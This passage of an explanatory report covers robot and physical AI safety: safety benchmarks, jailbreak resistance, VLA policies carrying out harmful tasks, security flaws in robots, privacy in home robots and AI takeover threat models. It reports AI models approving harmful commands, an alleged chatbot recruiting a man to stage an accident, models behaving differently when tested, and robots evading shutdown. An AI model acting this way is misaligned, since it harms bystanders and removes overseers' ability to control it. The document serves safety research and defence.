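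3. *Apply.* The finished rules go into the model's prompt. Before the robot acts, the model compares the proposed action with them and rejects it if it breaks one.

A short constitution is general but vague, while a long one covers more cases but can't cover everything. The generated constitutions did better than those written by people, and the best reached an agreement rate of 84.3%.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, that figure is the average of a normal mode and an adversary mode, in which the prompt works against safe behaviour. Without a constitution, the average was 58.6%. In normal mode alone, agreement rose only from 83.6% to 87.7%, which removes a quarter of the errors. If the two modes count equally and the same constitution produced both results, agreement in adversary mode must have risen from about 34% to about 81%.

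The rules seem to have added little to the model's existing knowledge of ordinary hazards. They mainly helped it keep applying that knowledge under pressure. Even with the rules, about one answer in eight was wrong in normal mode. A robot would make mistakes less often in a normal day, because the questions concentrate on risky situations, but mistakes in those situations could hurt someone.

### Videos, limits and requests for help

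Yes-or-no questions don't cover timing or the robot's own body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes ASIMOV-2.0, which adds generated images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The model has to recognise the risk and decide when to intervene. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics 1.5 was given a video of a child near an electrical outlet. It identified electric shock as the risk and put the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

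Whether an action is safe also depends on the robot. A box may be too heavy for one robot and fine for another, so the developer writes the robot's limits into the model's instructions, and the model has to choose actions within them. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about these limits before answering. These models kept to the limits best, and people can read the reasoning to find out why a model rejected an action.

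ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, is closer to real operation because it tests a model that is in charge of a robot. As described in Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to do four things:

- refuse a task that breaks an operating limit;
- trigger an intervention, such as a protective stop, when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- keep impossible or unfamiliar tasks away from the VLA;
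- ask a person for help when the instruction or the scene is unclear.

As described earlier, a VLA given an impossible instruction usually starts moving anyway. The third ability compensates for this weakness, because a planner can decline to pass the instruction on. In this test, the correct response is often to issue a command, or to issue none, rather than to give a judgement.

Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic without giving scores. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models on two other safety tests, one for following safety instructions and one for detecting people. A robot that asks its owner for help with every cup is very safe, but the owner will soon turn the requests off, so a useful score would also have to count unnecessary requests.

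### Resistance to disguised requests

The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's rules. A successful jailbreak of a robot can lead to a bad action, not just the bad answer a chatbot would give. The test presents disguised unsafe requests in dozens of scenes, and the model passes if it doesn't comply.

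Two sets of scores are in circulation. Both compare Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions in the new system, with Gemini Robotics ER 2:

| Report | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% |
| UA.News, relaying Ars Technica | 98.8% | 73.5% |

Neither report explains why the two pairs of scores differ. They may come from different parts of the test or different ways of counting. UA.News reports that the dataset has 1,500 prompts. If its scores cover all of them, about 400 disguised requests got past the older model and 18 got past the newer one. Failures fell by a factor of 22 on these figures and 36 on Infobae's, so the improvement is large either way.

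A high resistance score may not be enough against someone who keeps trying. If 1.2% of attempts succeed and each is independent, a persistent person has an even chance of success within 58 attempts. At 0.5%, it takes 139. The score also doesn't rule out excessive caution, because a model that refused every request would score 100%.

Outside tests of other models have had worse results. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports results from Robocurve, the group that had Astra stand bottles upright. Robocurve's dangerous tasks included stabbing a baby doll with a knife and putting a can of flammable material on a hob. The robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images.

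The news report doesn't define the threshold, so the 27% is hard to interpret. The jump to 88% is more informative. A model can't refuse to stab a baby it can't make out, and a greasy lens or a dark room might have some of the same effect as deliberate blurring. A robot could stop when the picture is unclear, which is one of the abilities ASIMOV-Agentic covers.

Refusals also varied by type of hazard. The Iranian news agency Mehr News, citing the Telegraph, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab the doll but put a can on a lit stove and a tool in a toaster. Perhaps safety training includes more examples involving knives and babies than toasters.

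### The King's College London and Carnegie Mellon study

In a study published in November 2025, every language model tested failed tests on discrimination or unsafe instructions. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that the models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compared losing them to having a leg broken. Several models rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, or to photograph someone in the shower without consent. One model proposed that a robot should show disgust on its face towards people of particular religions.

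Andrew Hundt, who co-authored the study at Carnegie Mellon, told Lindahl (2025) that robots can't yet reliably refuse or redirect harmful commands. Rumaisa Azeem, a co-author at King's, thinks AI systems that direct robots working near vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

These results concern what the models wrote, and no robot threatened anyone. "Feasible" is weaker than "acceptable", since the answer might mean only that a robot can physically hold a knife. The approvals for removing mobility aids are harder to dismiss. That command sounds like tidying up, and the harm becomes clear only when one considers the owner.

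The models were at least 13 months old by December 2026, and several generations have followed, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how Gemini 4 Argon or GPT-6.2 Astra would behave. But the ASIMOV tests deal mainly with physical danger, so good scores on them don't show whether newer models would treat people equally. A robot could serve one guest and ignore another without putting either in physical danger.

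### When the arm does what a language model would reject

All these scores measure a language model's judgement. In most robots, though, a VLA produces the movement, and two 2026 studies suggest that it may not apply the judgement of the model it was built from.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need nearly the same movement. In one simulated pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The pairs address a problem with ordinary safety tests, in which a clumsy robot looks safe because it fails at everything. If a robot completes the harmless task but not the dangerous one, there is some reason to credit it with caution.

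They trained the policy π0 on harmless demonstrations only and ran it on a real arm, using a soft mannequin for the baby and safe substitutes for other hazards. They then trained it again on a mixture in which half the examples showed the arm backing away from an unsafe request. These are the success rates, from 100 trials per instruction:

| Type of task | Harmless version | Unsafe version | Harmless, after refusal training | Unsafe, after refusal training |
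|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting something in an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Mean | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Before refusal training, the arm completed the unsafe tasks almost as often as the harmless ones, and the small difference isn't good evidence of caution. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a policy reached the point where harm was imminent, such as holding an object right at the socket. π0 reached that point in 61% of the unsafe tasks and completed 33%. It failed to finish the other 28%, which looks more like fumbling than refusal.

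All four policies tested in simulation became more dangerous as they became more skilful. Early in training they completed few tasks, safe or unsafe. By the end they completed more of both, although their training included no unsafe instructions. Harmless demonstrations do not teach a policy when not to use a movement.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave π0.5 the same simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, with either a harmless reason or a harmful one, such as making a dog sick. It succeeded in 97.1% of runs when the reason was harmless, 95.4% when the instruction implied the harm, 96.6% when it stated the harm as a fact and 95.4% when it announced the harm outright.

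A second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in all 560 runs that included a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless, because it couldn't process the extra sentence. In a test without harmless controls, these failures would look like perfect safety.

Karne and Balaji then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal features, to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. Its score is the chance that it rates a random harmful instruction as more harmful than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The probe was almost perfect on the vision-language model from which π0.5 descends. On π0.5 itself, it scored 0.03 lower for bluntly stated harm and 0.20 lower for implied harm. The second policy showed the same pattern relative to its parent model, with larger drops.

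This fits the idea that robot training erodes knowledge about harm along with other knowledge from pretraining, but doesn't prove it. The information may still be there in a form that a simple probe can't detect. On the original models, a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well as the probe, so the probe may have been partly detecting vocabulary. Both policies had also received further training on this particular set of tasks, which could explain some of the loss.

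Neither study tested whether a VLA's parent model would refuse the same request that the VLA was given. Chen and colleagues used a separate vision-language model as their judge. They think π0's training on movements may suppress or bypass what the underlying model knows. But a policy could also complete an unsafe task because it never took in the part of the instruction that made it unsafe. Some policies put salad dressing in a basket even when the instruction was random letters, which suggests they weren't relying on the instruction to choose their actions.

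### Adding a judge or teaching the policy

Developers can leave the policy unchanged and add a separate system that screens requests before they reach it. The simplest kind is a text filter. Karne and Balaji found that filters that companies had built for chatbots caught nearly all the openly harmful instructions but few that only implied harm, though people recognised most of those. A request to a robot is often harmful only because of who it will affect, and the wording may not mention them.

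A judge that is also given the camera image can do better. Chen and colleagues had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B check each task at the start and about every 20 steps, and stop the robot from moving if it found a danger. The model caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 93% of dangers to people, and about three-quarters of chemical and food hazards. It missed every threat to property, such as a request to throw away a wedding ring.

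The judge also raised false alarms on 10% of harmless tasks on average, and on 33% of those in the fire category. If the fire-category rate held in a real kitchen, a robot doing 30 harmless jobs a day near the stove would stop needlessly about ten times, giving its owner a strong incentive to turn the judge off.

Google DeepMind compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If a planner missed 1.2% of harmful requests and an independent judge missed 23% of those, only about 0.3% would get through. But two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same things. If both overlook the ring, the second adds no protection in that case.

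Refusal training changes the policy itself. In the real-arm trials shown in the table, the trained policy completed a harmful task in only two of 500 trials, with no loss of average success on harmless tasks. In simulation, training cut the share of unsafe runs in which π0 reached the brink of harm from 61% to 6%. However, the refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. The remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in the pairs of safe and harmful tasks that look most alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy partly learned surface patterns, so it may not refuse a type of hazard missing from its training.

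A robot also needs something safe to do instead of the forbidden task. A chatbot can decline, but an arm may already be holding the object when the judge steps in. In *HazardArena*'s training examples, the arm returns to a safe resting position before it reaches the critical point. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) deals with a later interruption, when the robot is already gripping a wine bottle that it must not put on the rack. Its method, SAFI, guides the robot to keep holding the bottle. A test that checked only whether the bottle reached the rack would score letting go of it as equally safe.

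## Break-ins, remote operators and recording in private places

A model that refuses harmful requests gives no protection against an intruder who takes over the robot's computer and commands the motors directly, because the model never receives those commands.

An intruder who breaks into a robot can expose files or stop work, as on an ordinary computer, but can also make the robot swing an arm at somebody. The intruder may also learn more than from a fixed security camera because, as Perlo and colleagues point out, a robot carries its cameras and microphones from room to room. Distance also protects other machines less well, because a hacked robot can walk close enough to its next target to attack it over Bluetooth.

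Robots of the same model usually run the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, write that a permanent internet connection lets a company control and update its whole fleet but also creates security and privacy risks. Without that connection, they add, somebody may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut the robots down or change their settings.

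### Unitree's robots in 2025

Much of the published research concerns the Chinese robot maker Unitree. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot's software, and an infected robot could then infect others nearby. All the robots shared the same built-in secret keys, so keys recovered from one worked on the rest.

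The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris warned that a real attacker could install hidden software that sends out data and blocks updates.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, UK, had meanwhile begun testing a Go2. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had tried to warn the force privately, but it ignored them.

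Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of internet traffic from a G1 that nobody had attacked. Every five minutes, without notifying the user, the robot sent a report on its battery, orientation, active programs, and the torque and temperature of every joint. The researchers also found a continuous audio stream inside the robot and software for sending video to the cloud, but could not confirm that sound or pictures left the robot.

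Their measurements leave room for doubt. A report of about 4,600 bytes every 300 seconds averages

4,600 × 8 / 300 ≈ 123 bits per second

but they give a rate of about 1.03 million bits per second for the main connection, some 8,400 times as much. That could have been a short peak, or the connection could have carried other data.

Unitree replied that its robots work offline unless the user authorises a connection. Once connected, the company said, they send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region (Pandaily, *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*, 2025). The confirmed contents of the reports mostly fit that description. The two sides still disagree about consent and whether the servers count as Chinese infrastructure.

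Other accounts go further than this evidence, but the brief's more cautious account seems more reliable. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the longer report behind the brief, lists audio and visual data in its summary among what the G1 transmitted. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also lists audio.

Researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get, so the published flaws don't show that the company is unusually careless. The brief rates the G1's security design as the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot. If another brand has no published flaws, that may only mean that nobody has looked.

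### Flaws published in 2026

In February 2026, GCVE (2026), a public database of security flaws, listed another weakness in the Go2. On some firmware versions, somebody on the same network could get the robot to run their own code without logging in. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes three later cases:

| Robot | What an intruder could reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|
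| Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid | Cameras, speakers and movement, from Bluetooth range | Cloud service fixed in July; September firmware reportedly blocks the attack |
| Shark robot vacuums | Another owner's vacuum and, on some models, its live camera, home map and Wi-Fi password | Fixed in the cloud in July |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use | Cameras, steering and emergency stop, from the robot's internal Wi-Fi | None reported |

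The security researcher Olivier Laflamme published the G1 flaws on 27 August, after reproducing them on four robots. They affected firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). By this time an intruder seems to have needed the particular robot's key, rather than one shared by the whole fleet, but Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme also got one G1 to attack another, though only with two robots in one room. It is unconfirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026).

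Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It fixed the cloud service within about two months, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, and Laflamme earned $6,700 in rewards. Owners still had no confirmed firmware fix to install when The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared on 28 August. Unitree released a firmware fix on 1 September, but Laflamme has not checked that it works.

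The Shark case suggests how many homes a single flaw can reach. Over 24 hours, the researcher who found the flaw saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region of the cloud service, and about 674,000 of the vacuums sent a reply associated with the vulnerable feature. The researcher took control of only one vacuum and had bought both machines used in the test.

In December, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON opened a database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics reports that 167 of the 255 records specific to robots describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255, about half, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The database counts published flaws, so it can't show how likely any one robot is to have a flaw.

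Finding flaws also takes less expertise than it used to. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for weaknesses in consumer robots, including a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton. The agent received only each product's name and access to the robot, according to IOActive (2026), a security company whose researcher contributed to the paper. Manufacturers can run the same kind of agent before they sell a robot, so whether these agents help attackers more than manufacturers depends partly on how quickly companies fix the flaws they find.

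Some attacks don't require a break-in. Alt and colleagues describe trials with real robots in which text on posters and bags bypassed the robots' language-based safety mechanisms in varied lighting and from different angles. Corrupted training data can also plant hidden behaviour in a robot policy, which may not appear until a particular object or phrase triggers it.

Owners can reduce the risk from Unitree's robots by putting them on a separate Wi-Fi network and turning off Bluetooth, as Mayoral-Vilches advised in 2025. A separate network keeps an intruder away from the household's other devices but doesn't make the robot secure.

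### Who can look through a home robot's cameras

Even a secure home robot may let a stranger see inside the house, because some makers sell help from remote human operators as part of the product. The American company 1X offers this help with its humanoid NEO, and Weave Robotics offers it with Isaac 0, a stationary laundry folder, and Isaac 1, a wheeled robot with two arms. The terms below come from SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* for NEO, and from New Atlas and from Halk TV's *Bu robot çamaşırlarınızı katlıyor, çarşafınızı değiştiriyor* for the Isaac robots.

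| | NEO | Isaac |
|---|---|---|
| When a person takes over | In a session that the owner schedules and then admits by voice or phone | When the robot gets stuck; on Isaac 0, for 5–10 seconds at a time |
| What that person receives | Video from two wide-angle cameras in the head, with people blurred | Camera video; Isaac 0 collects no audio |
| Protection for the household | Lights on the head change colour during a session; the owner can bar the robot from rooms | In privacy mode, Isaac 1 lowers itself until it faces the floor; hardware controls can disable the cameras |
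| Use of data for training | Yes, unless the owner refuses | Yes, on Isaac 0 |

1X gives the owner clearer control over when somebody looks in. Weave's hardware control may better guarantee that nobody can look in, because a physically disconnected camera can't record, regardless of what the software does. NEO's lights and forbidden rooms presumably depend on software, which an intruder might be able to change.

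In an earlier description of its robot, Weave Robotics wrote that users could request remote operation for a task. Halk TV reported that an operator steps in when Isaac 1 can't solve a problem, but didn't mention the owner approving each takeover. If no approval is needed, an operator could take over while someone is getting dressed in the same room.

NEO's protections also have limits. Blurring faces doesn't hide other private details, such as letters on a table, and keeping the robot out of the bathroom means it can't clean there. Even when NEO works by itself, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers, though the company promises not to store it. 1X also promises not to sell shared data or use it to build a profile of the user, and an owner can withdraw permission for training at any time.

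When owners refuse remote sessions, 1X loses data that would help train the robot. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, speaks of a social contract in which early buyers provide data from their homes. Many people seem unwilling. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll of followers in which 340 of 870 respondents called learning from in-home data awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy with it. People chose whether to answer, so the shares may not reflect the wider public. 1X presents remote operation as a temporary step towards autonomy, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

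The contracts in place when NEO's pre-orders opened were much less specific than these promises. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) required buyers to consent to the company's privacy policy. The version of 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) dated the day before covered contact details, payments and website use, but not video from a robot. Buyers would get the terms of sale only when invited to complete the purchase, and had until 14 days after the invitation to cancel and recover the deposit.

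Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, for a robot dog that businesses use, is more specific. It excludes images, audio and detailed three-dimensional scans from the routine performance data that the robot sends to the company. The company receives those only if the customer deliberately sends them.

An owner's consent doesn't cover guests, children or a visiting nurse, who may not know that the robot is recording or that somebody is operating it.

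### Misuse that has already happened

The clearest case of misuse arose from data collection rather than hacking. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes to provide training data, and contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. Some of the photographs, including one of a woman on a toilet, ended up in closed social-media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but iRobot and the labelling company called the sharing a breach of contract, according to SMARTmania. Better encryption would not have helped, because the workers needed to see the pictures to label them.

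Outsiders have also gained access to robots. Fortune (2026) reports that one man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. Unitree said that hackers illegally obtained the keys to a third-party cloud service for its older Go1 robot dog, altered data and took control. The company had discontinued the Go1 two years earlier, and later models don't use that service. But Makris had also found a backdoor in the Go1, so Unitree may have been describing researchers' tests rather than a criminal attack.

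Public evidence of attacks on humanoids comes mainly from demonstrations. A survey that Mayoral-Vilches quoted in 2025 reported no major, publicly documented cyberattack on one. Laflamme's takeovers of the G1 were tests, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. This is weak reassurance about the future, because few humanoids yet work in places worth spying on, and an owner might not notice an intrusion.

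### Restrictions on sellers and rules for products

Governments can restrict which companies sell robots or set security requirements for all robots. The United States took the first approach in July 2026, when it restricted new foreign-made mobile robots. The restriction exempts models that were already authorised, so it does not remove or fix robots with known flaws.

The case for restricting foreign robots rests partly on the concern that a foreign government could demand the data they collect. In their brief on the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that Chinese cybersecurity law may give the state access to data held on Chinese infrastructure. Protecting the robots against hackers would not prevent this access. But a rule based on nationality would not have covered the Roomba photographs or the open controls of the Vision 60, because both involved American companies.

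Product-security law applies more widely. VicOne, which sells security services for robots, lists the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and China's GB/T 45502-2025, a security baseline for service robots, among the relevant requirements. The EU act makes manufacturers of connected products responsible for handling security flaws after the sale. This could help with the half of recorded robot flaws that have no confirmed fix.

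The EU's AI Act adds cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems, which Alt and colleagues expect to include most advanced robots. They argue that good technical ways to meet those duties don't yet exist. European privacy law already requires anyone who collects personal data to have a lawful basis and to explain the collection to the people concerned. The G1 brief argues that the robot's unannounced reports break both rules, but this is the researchers' interpretation, not a regulator's decision. Joint temperatures alone reveal little about anyone, so the argument would be much stronger if someone confirmed that the robot also sends out sound or video.

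## What capable robots would change about large-scale AI risk

The harms described so far would mostly happen in one home, factory or fleet at a time. Some researchers also worry about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that people can no longer stop. Robots matter to this worry because of an argument with three premises:

1. AI systems today need people to do physical work.
2. That dependence limits what they can do against people's wishes.
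3. Large numbers of capable robots would weaken the limit.

### How much AI depends on people

AI still depends on people to build its power stations and data centres, mine the materials for its chips and fix whatever breaks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined AI as self-sufficient if the existing AI systems, factories, mines and robots could go on producing more AI indefinitely after every human had died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not by early 2036, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they don't disagree much about AI's present dependence on people. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people, and would like someone to count them properly.

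This dependence limits AI in two ways. First, a system that killed everybody would soon lose its electricity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a RAND team's investigation into whether AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that an AI system would need four things: extinction as its objective, control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to get people's help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. Capable robots would do much to let it carry on without people, and might give it some control of physical systems. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities might survive unless something sought them out.

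Second, people can raise the alarm or refuse to help. Suppose a harmful project needs n helpers, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten helpers and 0.004% for a thousand. Robots that cut the number of helpers from a thousand to ten would remove most of this protection, even though the project would still need people. Cotra similarly argues in the debate with Lee that once AI could manage with thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would become a serious concern.

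AI systems' dependence on people isn't complete protection, though. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs for them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI system that had permanently escaped human control wouldn't need to act quickly. On that view, dependence only delays the worst outcome, but the delay is valuable if people can use it to regain control.

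### Hiring people, and attacking computers

AI can already act in the physical world without robots by paying people. *RentAHuman*, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that the site claimed to have 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent with access to such a service gains the physical abilities of the people it hires, including driving cars and moving objects.

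So far, registered workers seem to greatly outnumber the jobs available. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job ads, or about one for every 49 workers. The jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who looked for work on the site for two days earned nothing.

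AI may also be able to get people's help without paying. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a pending lawsuit over Google's Gemini. The chatbot allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would eliminate a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The institute argues that a robot would not have needed a human. But if the allegation is true, the man did go to the airport, and a robot would have found no truck there either. The case is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can recruit someone than that its reliance on people prevents harm.

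The institute concedes that today's AI systems could more easily persuade people to do a task than do it with a robot. Hired people are therefore the greater concern for now, at least for small jobs. Someone asked to deliver one harmless-looking parcel may have no reason to refuse. Robots would make more difference to projects that would otherwise need many people for a long time, because some of those people would probably work out what they were part of.

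Another objection is that AI could do great damage through computers alone. In one scenario that RAND examined, AI took control of water and power systems as well as robots and drones. An attack on the water and power systems would not need a person or robot on site, because computers already control the pumps and switches. Robots would let AI do things that existing connected machines can't, such as carrying explosives to a storage tank or stopping a technician from restoring the power.

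### What a hijacked fleet could do, and for how long

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. They count self-driving vehicles and drones as robots, so the warning doesn't depend on humanoids. In their example, robots carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while self-driving vehicles block emergency services from getting through. The attacker could be a hostile government or an AI system acting on its own. Researchers have shown that one flaw can expose many robots of the same make, although nobody has used such a flaw in an attack like this.

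Robots also need charging, repair and spare parts. Lee thinks a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be worth using, and that today's humanoids are far less durable than a human body. This is a strong objection to the idea that robots could soon keep an AI civilisation running, but a much weaker one to the port example, which would need only a few hours of work from each machine. A humanoid that runs for four or five hours on a charge could do a lot of harm without recharging.

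Specialised knowledge may be harder to replace than parts. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades, because much of what the workers know about particular machines isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since automating chip production would be profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. They probably give such different dates mainly because they disagree about whether AI can learn these skills quickly.

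### Two proposals for a new field

In 2026, two new organisations proposed a field of physical AI safety. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking founded the Physical AI Safety Institute, and Alt and colleagues founded Convergent Robotics and set out their case in *Building safe physical AI*. Both organisations argue that methods for making chatbots safe won't automatically work on robots.

Rollback means withdrawing a faulty model and restoring an earlier one. A chatbot's developer can do this on its own servers, for every user at once. A robot often has to run its model onboard, in case its connection fails. That makes it harder for the developer to control which version runs, and easier for someone else to alter the model and remove its safeguards. If a robot has no permanent connection, someone may have to restore the earlier model in person, and restoring it doesn't undo what the robot has already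 done.

Testing is harder too. Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Alt and colleagues expect robot models to do the same in simulators, which look and feel artificial. A model might then behave well only in the simulator. Realistic tests cost far more, and some would be unethical, such as putting a real toddler beside a dangerous robot. Checking the result may also depend on another AI system's interpretation of the scene, which could be wrong.

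With capable robots, shutdown and containment become physical problems. A mobile robot might walk away from an off switch, which a chatbot can't do, and one with capable hands might remove its own safety hardware. Monitoring software also has to keep up with the robot's control loop. Factory engineers have long experience with stopping dangerous machines, but not ones that try to avoid being stopped. The proposal describes these as possibilities and gives no example of a robot that has resisted shutdown.

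Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's safeguards can fail when it controls a robot. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, while steering a robot, agreed to photograph confidential material and give it to the user. The institute says the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. One experiment can't establish how common such failures are, but the harmful kitchen tasks that robot policies completed in other tests are further evidence that they occur.

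The institute also calculates that companies have raised over $18.7 billion for robot models and humanoids, while dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". The safety estimate leaves out work inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, so it understates how much research there is, but the imbalance is probably still very large.

What the two groups ask for is modest:

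| | Physical AI Safety Institute | Convergent Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity | Training researchers | Attacking and testing models on real robots |
| Plans | 12-week fellowships with access to robots; two workshops a year; a free online course in 2027 | Realistic test environments; joint work with laboratories and robot makers |
| Looking for | Fellows, workshop papers and donations | Collaborators in biosecurity, cybersecurity and manufacturing |

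One proposed workshop challenge is to find the smallest change to an image or instruction that makes a robot act unsafely. Another is to build a monitor that detects when a robot is in a situation its policy can't handle. Both would be useful even if robots never contributed to a catastrophe.

Alt and colleagues would see less need for safety methods specific to robot models if strong physical skills could emerge from text alone, but they would still want physical monitoring. GPT-6 Astra's success with simulated arms is some evidence that such skills can emerge this way, although Astra also learned from images and still did badly at fine movements.

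Vermeer and colleagues would rather limit what robots can do in the first place. They favour specialised robots over general ones and would give each robot only the sensors, strength and computing power its job requires. They also suggest that robots accept software updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack a fleet over the internet, but it would also delay an urgent rollback until each robot returned to charge. The wireless shutdown they suggest would help in the meantime, provided an attacker couldn't use or block it.

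### Robots that build robots

If robots could build more robots, and the factories for them, their numbers might grow much faster than people alone could build them. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a $100,000 humanoid could return 200% of its cost each year and so pay for itself in under six months. If owners spent the earnings on more robots, their number could double within months, and outside investment could speed this up further. The estimate assumes that the time needed to build factories would not limit growth.

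Today's robots earn much less. In the factory example used earlier, 16 robots saved five jobs per shift, so over three shifts each robot saves 0.94 of a job, or about $47,000 a year if a job costs $50,000 a year. A robot with Digit's purchase price of $200,000 and maintenance fee of $36,000 a year would need about 18 years to pay for itself, probably longer than it would last. A robot at the average humanoid price of $29,600, with free maintenance, would pay for itself in under eight months. The argument depends heavily on whether cheap robots become able to do the work and how often they break.

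*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates the robots that human-run industry produces from those that other robots help to produce. A simplified version of this idea is

robots added per year = M + (r − d)R

where M is the number that human-run industry builds each year and R is the number of robots at work. r is the number of new robots each working robot accounts for in a year, including its share of the mining and parts-making. d is the fraction that wear out each year. Growth sustains itself only if r is larger than d. If robots last four years, d is 0.25, so each robot has to account for more than one new robot in its lifetime. With r at 0.6, the number would double about every two years even if people stopped building robots. In the paper's full model, r also rises as robots become more numerous. The paper treats this second source of robots as hypothetical, and r is probably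 close to zero for humanoids today.

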